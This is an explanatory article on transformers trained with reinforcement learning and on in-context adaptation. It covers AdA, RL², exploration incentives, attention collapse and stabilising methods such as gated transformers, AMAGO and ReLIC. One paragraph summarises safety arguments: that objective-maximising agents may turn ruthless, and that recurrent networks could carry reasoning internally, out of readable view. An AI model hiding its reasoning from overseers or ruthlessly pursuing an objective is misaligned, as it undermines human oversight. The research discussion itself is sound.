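# Transformers trained from scratch with reinforcement learning, and how they adapt in context

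## Transformers, reward and learning without weight changes

A transformer is a kind of neural network that processes sequences, and almost all large language models are transformers. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the system so that its later actions bring more reward. Transformers became known for predicting text, and the best-known reinforcement-learning systems used other kinds of network to play games, but researchers have since trained transformers with reinforcement learning too. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), a transformer trained on reward from scratch, meaning that its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, started at random values. On an unfamiliar task in a simulated 3D world, AdA improves within minutes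 without any change to its weights.

A system's architecture is the design of its network, including its layers, attention and memory. Its training objective is the quantity that training improves, such as accuracy at predicting the next word, or total reward. An engineer can change either without changing the other.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, in a language model) and turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was built for translation and had six layers for the input sentence, six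 for the output, and vectors of 512 numbers.

Attention works with three vectors that the network computes at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the network takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on. This gives one score per position. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and the result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share:

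Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence, and d is the length of a key. Suppose three positions get scores of 2, 0 and 0 after the division by √d. Softmax gives the first a share of about 79% and each of the others about 11%, so the output is mostly a copy of the first position's value. The network computes these shares afresh for every sequence, using weight matrices for the queries, keys and values that stay the same from one input to the next. A network with fixed weights can therefore treat the same token differently depending on what came before it.

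When a transformer generates a sequence, a mask stops each position from using later ones. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token.

A recurrent network instead reads one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a fixed-size summary that it recomputes from the previous summary and the new item. The LSTM and the GRU are two common versions. Information from a thousand steps ago must be preserved through a thousand updates of the summary, whereas a transformer can retrieve it in a single attention step. However, the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length, and a transformer has no direct access to anything that has left its context window, the stretch of sequence it can take in.

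A transformer outputs a probability for each entry in a numbered list, and an engineer can decide whether the numbers stand for words or something else. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind transformer with 1.2 billion weights that covers 604 tasks. Numbers from 0 to 31,999 stand for pieces of text. Atari button presses reuse the low end of that range, and the 1,024 numbers from 32,000 upwards stand for levels of a continuous quantity, such as the torque on a robot's joint. Software outside the network turns the chosen number into a word, a joystick move or a motor command. In a game, the next screen then joins the sequence and the cycle repeats. Reed and colleagues trained Gato purely by prediction, on text, captioned images and the recorded actions of other agents, but they note that reinforcement learning would have been possible in principle.

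### Reward in a dark room

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, used a test called Dark Room, a nine-by-nine grid in which one cell is the goal. The agent starts in the centre and has 20 steps. At each step it observes only its own coordinates, then moves left, right, up or down, or stays where it is. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

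The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities over the five actions. In the systems discussed here the policy is a neural network. The return is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sense of the scale: with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Training changes the weights so as to raise the expected return.

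Reward gives a model much less information than next-token prediction does. A language model in training gets the correct answer at every position, because the text contains the next token, and training raises the probability of that token. In Dark Room, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal does not show which of the earlier moves helped, and a string of zeros does not show what the agent should have done instead. The agent's behaviour also determines which data it gets, so an agent that never reaches the goal has no successes to learn from.

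### Why memory matters

The observation in Dark Room doesn't include the location of the goal. If the goal is in the top left corner in one task and the bottom right in another, the agent first observes the coordinates of the centre in both. A policy that uses only the current observation must then give the same action probabilities in both tasks, no matter how long it was trained. Researchers call a setting like this partially observable. This is normal for anything that moves around in a world. Murphy gives the example of a maze, where the same view of a door could come from many different places, and each place may call for a different move.

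An agent can make up for the missing information by remembering what it has observed. If it has crossed a cell without receiving a reward, the goal is not there, and it can search the remaining cells. In theory, the ideal memory is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the hidden world given everything observed so far. Computing this exactly is infeasible in most problems, so agents approximate it by storing past observations, which takes a lot of space, or by compressing them. A transformer roughly does the first, up to the length of its window, and a recurrent network does the second.

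Twenty steps cover at most about a quarter of the 81 cells, so one run will often end before the agent finds the goal. If the reset erases the agent's memory, the agent has to start the search over. Otherwise, it can skip the cells it has already searched and, once it has found the goal, go straight there in every later run.

An attempt is one run at a task, from its start to its reset. A lifetime is a series of attempts at one task during which the agent keeps its memory. Research papers use different terms for these. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, call an attempt an "episode" and a lifetime a "trial". The AdA team swaps the two terms, which it acknowledges in a footnote. Laskin and colleagues use "episode" for an attempt. A reader who misses the swap may misunderstand how long the agent keeps its memory.

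### Learning in weights and learning in context

Ordinary reinforcement learning stores what an agent learns in its weights, through a long series of small changes. According to Duan and colleagues, the Atari agents of the mid-2010s needed nearly 40 days of nonstop play to master one game, while the human player in the same comparison needed two hours. The agents had to start over for each new game.

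RL² is a recurrent network, a GRU, that learns in context by receiving its past actions and rewards as part of its input. One test used bandit problems, in which a player tries to win the most from a row of slot machines in a limited number of pulls. Each machine pays 1 with a fixed, hidden probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the trained network averaged 83.5 over 1,000 different problems. Random pulling averaged 49.9, and the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians designed for such problems, averaged 82.8. A player who knew the best machine beforehand would average about 91. The first pull on a new problem can only be a guess, worth 0.5 on average, so a mean above 0.83 per pull implies that the network improved as it went along. Its weights did not change during those pulls, so whatever it learned about the machines was stored in its hidden state.

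With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² did worse than the Gittins index, averaging 438.9 against 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. The network was evidently capable of playing better, but training it on reward had not taught it to.

In meta-reinforcement learning, slow weight changes over many tasks produce a network that can learn a new task quickly in context. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting policy as one whose action probabilities depend on the current observation and a context, such as the history of the task so far. Its performance improves as relevant context accumulates. The usual explanation is that the network carries out some reinforcement-learning algorithm internally each time it computes an output, but the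 survey presents this as a hypothesis. A network could also improve just by recognising which of its training tasks the new one resembles.

In-context reinforcement learning requires an agent to improve through its own actions and the rewards they bring. A language model that picks up a format from examples in a prompt is also adapting in context, but someone else supplied the examples. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns that a method can use a transformer, train on recorded behaviour and be tested on new tasks without showing this ability. Laskin and colleagues point out that Gato, for example, can adapt when given an expert's demonstration but does not improve by trial and error. They suspect this is because its training contexts were too short to show an agent getting better. Their remedy, algorithm distillation, trains a transformer on records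 of agents as they learn.

Researchers now study the same thing in language models. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) keeps the weights frozen and fills the prompt with transcripts of past attempts and their rewards. It concludes that the process is closer to ordinary learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

### Architecture and training objective as separate choices

Architecture and training objective give four combinations, and researchers have built systems of all four kinds.

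| | Trained to predict | Trained on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Gato (2022) | AdA (2023) |
| Recurrent network | xLSTM 7B (2025) | RL² (2016) |

The bottom left cell may be the least familiar. Recurrent networks dominated language modelling before 2017, and some researchers have gone back to them. *xLSTM* (2024) compared an updated LSTM with Llama, a transformer design, and other alternatives, at sizes of up to 1.3 billion weights and on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The updated LSTM predicted the next token best. The larger model in *xLSTM 7B* (2025) ranked in the middle among language models of about seven billion weights, several of which were trained on much more data. Competent text prediction evidently does not require a transformer, just as we know from AdA that learning from reward does not require a recurrent network.

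The familiar comparison, though, is between language models and classic game-playing agents, which differ in both architecture and training. Language models are usually transformers first trained to predict human text. Classic game-playing agents learned from reward, and used recurrent networks or simpler ones with hardly any memory. A difference in how the two groups behave could therefore come from the architecture or the training. Today's language models complicate the comparison further, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning after the prediction stage. They still differ from AdA because their reinforcement learning starts with a network already trained on human text.

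People who call language models safer than reinforcement-learning agents may be referring to their training or their architecture. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced systems trained to imitate others would probably not cause human extinction. Steven Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, credits the mildness of present language models to their imitation of people, and expects powerful agents built to maximise an objective to be ruthless unless someone discovers how to prevent it. Both arguments concern training and would apply equally to a recurrent network. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) focus on architecture in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. A standard transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it outputs a token, so a long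 chain of reasoning must pass through text that people can read, while a recurrent network could carry much more of it internally. AdA has a language model's architecture but not its training on human behaviour, so whether a claim about the safety of language models extends to AdA depends on which difference the claim relies on.

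## Making exploration pay during training

Anyone building an agent like AdA first has to choose what to reward and over what period. An agent explores when it acts to gain information, and exploits when it uses the information it already has. Exploring usually means giving something up, such as time or the higher reward a familiar option would have brought. If training counts only the reward from the current attempt, an agent that explores to do better in later attempts scores worse than one that doesn't, so training eliminates this kind of exploration.

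### Reward over a whole lifetime

In RL², Duan and colleagues dealt with this by counting reward over the whole lifetime. The training program draws a task at random, clears the network's memory and lets the agent make k attempts. Besides its observations, actions and rewards, the network receives a flag showing whether an attempt has just ended. After many lifetimes on many tasks, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights, θ, to increase

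J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ]

where n is the last step of the last attempt, and E is an average over the tasks and over chance events within them. This is the expected return as before, except that the sum runs on through the resets. A reward in the last attempt therefore counts in favour of the early actions that made it possible.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues developed nearly the same method at about the same time, using an LSTM. Their training algorithm uses reward to change the weights, and the network also receives reward as an input. After training, reward affects the agent only through that input. When they removed reward from the input and left everything else unchanged, the agents did no better than chance on the bandit problems.

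### A two-armed example

Suppose a task has two arms, like those of a slot machine, and each attempt is a single pull. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. In 30% of tasks, arm B always gives a reward of 1, and in the rest it always gives 0. The agent starts each task without knowing which kind it is.

An agent that stays with A earns 0.5k over k attempts. An agent that tries B first earns 0.3 on average from that attempt and can then keep the better arm, which yields 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.5 with probability 0.7, or 0.65 on average. Its expected total is 0.3 + 0.65(k − 1) = 0.65k − 0.35.

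| Attempts (k) | Always A | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.55 |

Trying B reduces reward by 0.2 on the first attempt and increases it by 0.15 on each later one, so the agent needs three attempts for a net gain.

If the builder wipes the agent's memory between attempts, exploring never increases the agent's expected reward, however large k is. The agent starts every attempt with the same information, so it can only pull B with some fixed probability q. Its expected reward is then 0.5 − 0.2q per attempt, which is highest when q is zero.

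Heavy discounting can have the same effect. If there are three attempts and each counts for 0.7 times as much as the one before, the later gains come to 0.15 × (0.7 + 0.49), or about 0.18, which is less than the initial loss of 0.2. Some methods instead count only the final attempt. Exploring then carries no penalty and gives a higher return with just two attempts (0.65 against 0.50), but the agent has no incentive to limit its losses while it explores.

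Wang and colleagues trained an agent on a harder problem of this kind. One of the eleven arms gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1. The last arm's reward showed which arm was best, so 0.2, for example, meant the second arm. The agent had five pulls. It learned to start with the informative arm, even though that arm's reward averaged 0.55 and a random choice among the other ten would have averaged 1.4. It then pulled the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one until it found the 5 would have given an average total of 11.

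### Acting on a belief

In the two-armed example, the best choice depends on how many attempts remain and on the probability that B is the good kind. This probability starts at 0.3 and becomes 1 or 0 after one pull of B. In most tasks, a single attempt leaves more doubt. For example, suppose an arm wins with an unknown probability, and all values were equally likely beforehand. After two wins in three pulls, the chance of winning the next pull is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%.

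Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why training over many tasks should produce agents that act on beliefs like these. The training program draws a task m but doesn't show it to the network, which has only the history h of what has happened so far. Given that history, the next observation o has probability

P(o | h) = Σₘ P(o | m, h) P(m | h)

where P(m | h) is the probability of each task in light of the history. Nobody has to program this calculation into the network. Among all the lifetimes in training that begin with the same history, the different tasks turn up in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives, so the policy that earns most on average is the one that suits this mixture. Such a policy is called Bayes-optimal. It explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, given the range of tasks and the length of the lifetime.

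Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough that they could compute the optimal answer. After training, their LSTMs behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. They then fitted a translation from each network's memory states to those of the optimal agent, and found that the translated states largely led to the same outputs. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks preserve distinctions that don't matter. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave an optimal coin predictor in the same state, but may leave a network in two different ones. The structural evidence is weaker for the bandits, because even the memory states of untrained networks matched fairly well.

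The theory assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, with enough memory to hold its belief about the task, and that training finds that policy. Ortega and colleagues call the second of these "a very strong assumption". It did not hold for RL² with 50 slot machines, where the network trained on reward performed worse than the Gittins index.

Even a perfectly trained agent is optimal only for the kinds of tasks it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of arms whose winning probabilities always added up to one, so a loss on one arm was evidence in favour of the other. These agents did worse than agents trained on independent arms when both were tested on independent arms.

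### Choosing the tasks

An agent has no reason to adapt if one fixed behaviour does well on every task. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) calculates when learning is worthwhile in a two-armed bandit. The first arm always gives a reward of 0. The second gives noisy rewards, and its average reward varies from task to task around −1. If the averages differ little between tasks, the second arm is almost never worth pulling. If individual rewards are too noisy, the agent can't tell whether the arm is good until too few pulls are left to benefit. In both cases the best policy is to pull the first arm every time. With more pulls per task, learning becomes worthwhile in more of these settings, and the LSTM agents trained in the paper followed the same pattern.

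The tasks must also look alike at the start. Suppose B were green whenever it gave a reward of 1 and red whenever it gave 0. An agent could then pick the better arm on its first attempt and get a total reward of 0.65k, more than any agent that explores, without using reward from earlier attempts. Its score would start high and not rise, and removing reward from its input would make no difference.

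An agent can also rely on recognition in a less obvious way, by exploring just enough to work out which training task it is facing. Moeini and colleagues describe a hypothesis that early agents such as RL² did this, which would explain why they did well on tasks like those in training but generalised poorly beyond them. A test on a two-armed bandit can't distinguish this from a more general ability to learn, because the agent has nothing to learn there except which task it is facing.

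Some tasks have to be easy enough for an agent with random weights to succeed occasionally, or it gets no reward to learn from. Duan and colleagues trained RL² to find a target in small 3D mazes, with a reward of +1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.04 per step. The results varied greatly with the network's starting weights. AdA's developers found that most randomly drawn tasks were too hard or too easy to be useful, and used an automatic curriculum to select the ones in between.

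### Agents that never explore

An agent can fail to explore even when its lifetime is long enough for exploration to increase its total reward. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, trace this failure to the start of training, when the agent makes poor use of anything it discovers.

In the two-armed example, suppose that after testing B, the agent picks the better arm with probability c on each later attempt. Over six attempts it earns 1.05 + 2.5c on average. If it chooses at random, c is 0.5 and the total is 2.30, compared with 3.00 for always pulling A. Exploring does better only if c exceeds 0.78. Training may teach the agent to avoid B well before c gets that high, and the agent then never finds a good B and can't practise exploiting one. A longer lifetime hardly helps, since c still has to exceed 0.70 with 100 attempts.

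Norman and Clune tested this with a bandit whose first arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The other arms averaged 0 across tasks, but the best of them gave more than the first. In four out of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first arm, for a total reward of 50 over 100 pulls. Thompson sampling, a standard method that randomly draws a plausible value for each arm given the rewards so far and pulls the arm with the highest value, averaged 123.3. When the researchers lowered the first arm's reward to 0, RL² did well, even though less reward was available. The network and its memory were evidently adequate, and the obstacle was the reward lost by exploring.

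The same thing happened in a maze with three reward sites, each worth +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. In all five runs RL² learned to spin on the spot and earned nothing. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA may have a similar weakness, because its developers reported that it always maximised the reward of the current attempt.

First-Explore trains two policies that share most of a transformer. The exploiting policy is trained to maximize reward in a single attempt. The exploring policy gets credit only when the exploiting policy does better afterwards, so its losses don't count against it. After training, the researchers choose how many attempts to use for exploring before switching to the exploiting policy. First-Explore averaged 127.7 on the bandit and 0.47 in the maze, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64.

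The drawback is that penalties have little effect on the exploring policy. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that endangers people while experimenting with a new recipe. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes a similar option for language-model search agents, in which designated exploration attempts earn no reward and training uses only the rewards from later attempts.

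Researchers also use temporary bonuses. In their bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out, and reduced it to zero over the course of training. This may have helped the agent learn to give up immediate reward for information. Bonuses don't always work, though. HyperX, a method with a fading bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, averaged only 0.07 in Norman and Clune's maze.

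An agent caught in this trap earns about the same on its last attempt as on its first. That alone doesn't prove that training failed, since staying with the safe option can be the best policy. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks, differing only in their random starting weights, on a problem where exploring was barely the better choice. Some never pulled the uncertain arm, while the rest explored and learned from it. A single training run on such a problem could therefore be misleading about what the objective produces.

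Training with short lifetimes can also leave an agent unprepared for longer ones. Duan and colleagues gave RL² two attempts per maze during training. In testing, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, so it was clearly using information from the first. On attempts three to five, the average rose again to between 42.6 and 43.9. It also sometimes searched for the target again after already finding it. Similarly, an agent trained with two attempts in the two-armed example would be right to stay with A, but its training would not prepare it to try B if it later had six attempts.

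### Exploration from reward alone

Exploration bonuses and separate exploring policies may be unnecessary in some settings. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a transformer to estimate the value of each action and always take the one with the highest estimate, with no bonus for exploring. They started from Llama 3.2 3B, a language model already trained on text, rather than from scratch.

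Scores on a three-armed bandit were scaled so that random play gets 0 and always choosing the best arm gets 1. With an average of 30 attempts per task, the agent scored 0.70, against 0.61 for Thompson sampling. With an average of one, its score fell to 0.04, and with a context window of only 32 tokens it did no better than random. Both results fit the two-armed example, where exploring helps only if the task repeats and the agent remembers it.

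More surprisingly, the bandit agent did about as well when training ignored all reward after the current attempt. By the arithmetic above, such an agent should never give up immediate reward to explore. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the transformer's value estimates vary seemingly at random when it has little evidence, which would make its choices resemble Thompson sampling. If so, the agent explores without weighing the future benefit of information. True Thompson sampling would pull B 30% of the time at the start of the two-armed example, even if only one attempt remained and the pull would lose money on average. But in a grid world, where reaching a goal takes several steps, ignoring later attempts during training lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

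Rentschler and Roberts's experiments show that a reward-only objective can produce exploratory behaviour when the training data are varied enough, but they don't show that an agent starting from random weights would gather such data for itself. The training data came from uniformly random actions, so they included the results of every kind of choice, whichever actions the network favoured. An agent that collects its own data can stop trying an option before it has learned to use it, which is the problem Norman and Clune describe. The tests also began with a context already full of random play.

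The agent also has to remember far enough back to use what it finds. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) includes a grid with an invisible path, where a wrong step sends the agent back to the start. A wrong step is useful only if the agent remembers where it happened. *METTA* (2026) compares three agents over ten attempts at mazes where reward is rare. Even at the end of training, two earlier designs, TrMRL and ECET, tended to repeat similar searches from one attempt to the next. The new agent, which has a longer-lasting memory, searched widely at first and then headed more directly for the goal.

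## Keeping a transformer stable under reinforcement learning

For several years, researchers could hardly train a transformer on reward, even though its ability to look back at any observation in its window should make it a good memory for an exploring agent. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) tested a standard transformer on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds. On a scale where random actions score 0 and a human scores 100, the transformer averaged 5.0 after 10 billion training steps, while an LSTM trained with the same algorithm averaged 99.3.

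### Why reward is harder than text

Unlike a language model's fixed training text, an agent's data change with its policy, so layers that have adjusted to one kind of input soon receive another. *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL* (2025) notes that transformers are already sensitive to their training settings, and that shifting data make this worse. Developers of language models usually follow a schedule that gradually raises the learning rate (the size of each weight change) and later lowers it. Such a schedule is hard to plan for an agent because nobody knows in advance when its policy will improve.

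The training signal is also noisier. The return that follows an action depends on chance and on everything the agent does afterwards. Many algorithms reduce this noise by training a critic, a network that estimates the return Q(h, a) to expect from taking action a after history h. The critic learns to match the target

y = r + γQ(h′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, and h′ and a′ are the next history and action. Since the target contains the critic's own estimate, one error can lead to others.

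Attention that settles on the wrong position early in training can also be hard to correct. Suppose the attention scores for three positions grow from 2, 0 and 0 to 20, 0 and 0. The first position's share of attention rises from 79% to more than 99.9999%. Small changes in the scores then barely affect the output, so training has almost no signal for shifting attention elsewhere, even if the first position is irrelevant. The agent may also act badly and therefore collect few of the examples it needs to learn what it is missing.

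Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, observed this collapse in transformers used as critics. As they made the networks larger, attention concentrated on a few tokens, and in one case the success rate fell from 46% to 6%. They trained on a fixed set of recorded data, so a changing policy can't have caused the problem by altering the agent's experience. To prevent the collapse, they added a term to the loss that keeps the entropy of each layer's attention shares near a target. This entropy, −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, measures how evenly attention is spread. For three positions, it is 1.10 when the shares are equal, 0.67 for the scores 2, 0 and 0, and almost zero for 20, 0 and 0. With the extra term, the largest network did up to 43% better than the smallest, whereas earlier methods got worse with size.

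### Gated connections

Each attention step or feed-forward network in a transformer computes an output y from a vector x, and the transformer adds y to x. The original design then normalises the sum, rescaling its numbers to a standard average and spread. This alters the vector at every layer, even before the network has learned anything useful. Parisotto and colleagues instead normalised only the copy of x that enters the attention step or feed-forward network. If the outputs y are close to zero at first, x passes through every layer almost unchanged. This reordering raised the DMLab-30 score from 5.0 to 107.0.

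They next replaced the addition with a gate, which they adapted from the GRU:

r = σ(Wᵣy + Uᵣx)

z = σ(W_z y + U_z x − b)

ĥ = tanh(W_g y + U_g(r ⊙ x))

g(x, y) = (1 − z) ⊙ x + z ⊙ ĥ

The function σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices W and U are learned during training. The gate z sets how much of x to replace with the new content ĥ.

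Parisotto and colleagues started b at 2. If the other terms are near zero, this makes z about 0.12, so each gate passes 88% of x. A four-layer network has eight gates, so about 36% of the original vector passes through all of them. If b started at 0, each gate would pass half, and less than 0.5% would pass through all eight.

The agent can therefore begin by reacting to its current observation, with little interference from a memory that is still useless. In many tasks it has to learn such reactions first, since remembering the way through a maze doesn't help an agent that can't yet move through it. The researchers tested this in a maze where an apple is hidden in a fixed place and the agent reappears at a random location each time it collects the apple. They trained a four-layer network ten times with b = 2 and ten times with b = 0, and it learned much faster with b = 2.

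The full gated transformer scored 117.6 on DMLab-30. It had 66.4 million weights, compared with 28.6 million for the standard transformer, but a thinner version with 22.4 million still scored 111.5, so the improvement doesn't depend on extra weights. The gates also made training more stable. In 25 maze runs with varied settings, the training loss diverged in 16% of runs for the reordered transformer without gates and in none for the gated version. The standard transformer never diverged either, so a finite loss is poor evidence that an agent is learning.

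Some developers give the network easier training before it has to learn from reward alone. *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL* proposes an online pretraining stage. AdA's developers used distillation from a teacher agent, a technique that Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) discuss in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

### One transformer for policy and value

Parisotto and colleagues used an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from what the current policy has just done. Off-policy algorithms store past experience and reuse it many times. They usually process the history with separate networks for the policy and the critic, plus slowly updated copies for computing targets. Each training step therefore has to process the history several times, which takes a lot of computation when the history is long. Researchers who had tried sharing one network between the policy and the critic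 repeatedly found it unstable.

*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) successfully trained one transformer shared between an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values. The transformer processes the history once, and the actor and critic are small networks that use its output. A single loss trains all three together. The policy term of this loss favours actions with high estimated values, so training could lower it by inflating the estimates. AMAGO prevents this by stopping the policy term from changing the critic's own weights.

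Fixes that had worked for on-policy transformers failed in this setting. The main problem was again attention collapse. Grigsby and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that reward encourages it because an agent may need to recall one particular moment from a long history, whereas text contains many kinds of pattern. Training then keeps raising the attention score for that moment. They added further normalisation and constrained the weight matrices so that scores couldn't grow so easily. They also switched to an activation function that still passes some signal when its input is negative, which helps the network remain able to learn.

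AMAGO also gives distant rewards more weight than most earlier agents do. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004, and with 0.999 it is worth about 0.37. Higher discount factors tend to make training unstable, so AMAGO learns value estimates for several discount factors at once and normally chooses actions using a discount factor of at least 0.999.

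The researchers tuned AMAGO on one task from POPGym, a collection of memory tests, and used the same settings on 38 others. On a scale where the worst existing method in each task gets 0 and the best gets 1, AMAGO averaged 0.95. On nine tasks that depend heavily on recall, it scored 0.999 and a GRU agent scored 0.19. The algorithm may explain some of this difference, because the GRU agent learned on-policy, but AMAGO also did better with a transformer than with a GRU. A simpler version that shared the transformer but lacked the other changes collapsed in nine of the 39 tasks, while AMAGO remained stable in all of its more than 120 runs.

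In another test, the agent had to remember a cue from the first step and use it at the last. AMAGO learned to do this with the two 10,000 steps apart, at which point the graphics processor ran out of memory. Recalling a single cue is much simpler than learning an unfamiliar task, but an agent that can't do it is unlikely to make use of distant experience.

### Turning failures into training data

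A stable network still learns little if it almost never gets a reward. In tasks with instructions, AMAGO addresses this by changing the instruction after the run. Suppose an agent must collect wood, make a pickaxe and collect iron, with a reward of 1 for each goal completed in order. It collects wood, drinks from a lake and runs out of time, earning a total of 1. AMAGO can replace the stored instruction with one in which drinking follows collecting wood, so the same actions earn 2. An off-policy algorithm can then learn from the run as an example of carrying out the new instruction, even though the agent was following a different one.

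In a 15-by-15 maze with up to three destinations, AMAGO could learn without relabelling. In a 30-by-30 maze, relabelling was crucial because random wandering almost never earned a reward.

Relabelling also helped the agent discover new skills in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Many of Crafter's goals have prerequisites, such as gathering materials before making a tool. Practice on relabelled sequences teaches the agent to complete several known goals in a row, which brings it to situations where it may achieve a new one by chance. When Grigsby and colleagues relabelled only single goals, the agent could no longer complete the advanced goals. It also needed to see the whole instruction at the start, rather than one goal at a time.

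This method requires software that can recognise which goals the agent has reached. It wouldn't help with a slot machine, because a pull that pays nothing doesn't achieve some other goal.

### Rewards on different scales

An agent that trains on many tasks may learn only those with the largest rewards, because a standard critic minimises the squared difference between its estimate and the target. If an estimate is 10% off, the squared error is 10,000 for a return of 1,000 but 0.01 for a return of 1. Even if the tasks start with similar rewards, their returns drift apart as the agent masters some before others. A separate critic for each task would help, but the developer would have to label every task, and a new task would have no critic.

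*AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) turned value estimation into classification. It first compresses returns with sign(x) ln(1 + |x|), which behaves like a logarithm. Returns of 1,000 and 1,100 become 6.91 and 7.00, while 1 and 1.1 become 0.69 and 0.74, so equal percentage errors become similar in size. The critic then assigns probabilities to a row of fixed values. A target of 2.3, for instance, becomes a 70% probability on 2 and 30% on 3. Training raises the critic's probabilities for those values, much as it does for the next token in a language model.

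The policy's loss needed a similar change. AMAGO-2 trains the policy to imitate stored actions that the critic rates above the policy's own average, regardless of how far above average they are. The policy therefore learns only from actions already in the data, and loses some of the exploration that comes from trying whatever the critic rates highly.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which one agent learned five video games together. Grigsby and colleagues multiplied the rewards in the easiest game by 100 and divided those in another by 10. Agents trained with standard losses still did fairly well in the easiest game but failed to improve in the other four. Agents trained with the new losses were much less affected. On a set of memory games whose returns all lay between −1 and 1, the two kinds of loss did about equally well, as one would expect if scale was the problem.

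On 45 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, AMAGO-2's success rate after 100 million steps was more than twice that of RL² at the same point, and 1.4 times what RL² reached after 400 million. The new losses also did much better in eight of ten Atari games with their original scores. But balanced training didn't guarantee adaptation. When the agent had two attempts at each layout in 68 kinds of grid-world task, the first attempt helped with the second in only a few kinds.

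### How much memory, and at what cost

Making a history 16 times longer, from 4,000 steps to 64,000, multiplies the pairs of positions that attention compares by 256. It also slows on-policy training, because the agent normally has to complete the whole history before each weight update. At 64,000 steps per update, the tens of thousands of updates that agents commonly need to learn navigation would take billions of steps.

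*ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated robot to find small objects in houses using its camera. ReLIC updates the weights every 256 steps, while the history is still growing. Each of these updates trains on the newest steps but lets the network use all earlier steps as context, and a final update trains on the whole history.

ReLIC also changes the attention step. Softmax makes a standard transformer attend to something even when nothing in its history is relevant. ReLIC adds an extra position with a learned key and, in the main experiments, a value of zero. If three real positions each score 0 and the extra one scores 5, the extra position gets 98% of the attention and the output is close to zero. In smaller houses, ReLIC succeeded 90% of the time after 200 million training steps with this change, and under 40% without it. Removing the frequent updates cut the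 improvement over a lifetime from 25 percentage points to 5.

In houses it had never seen, ReLIC found the object on 23% of first attempts and 43% of attempts after 15 earlier ones. An agent trained on 4,000-step histories kept improving when given a 32,000-step memory, and succeeded more than 55% of the time after 80 attempts. Another agent, trained with 64,000 steps, kept improving over 175 attempts. The other designs in the comparison did not improve from one attempt to the next. One was a version of AdA's architecture, but its memory covered only 1,024 steps, or about two full-length attempts. When the researchers lengthened that memory in a version without gates, training became unstable.

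ReLIC probably doesn't explore to help later attempts. Its discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away, the maximum length of one attempt, counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. It can still improve across attempts because searching for one object reveals where others are. This ability appeared late in training. Agents trained for 157 million steps or fewer did no better on later attempts than on the first.

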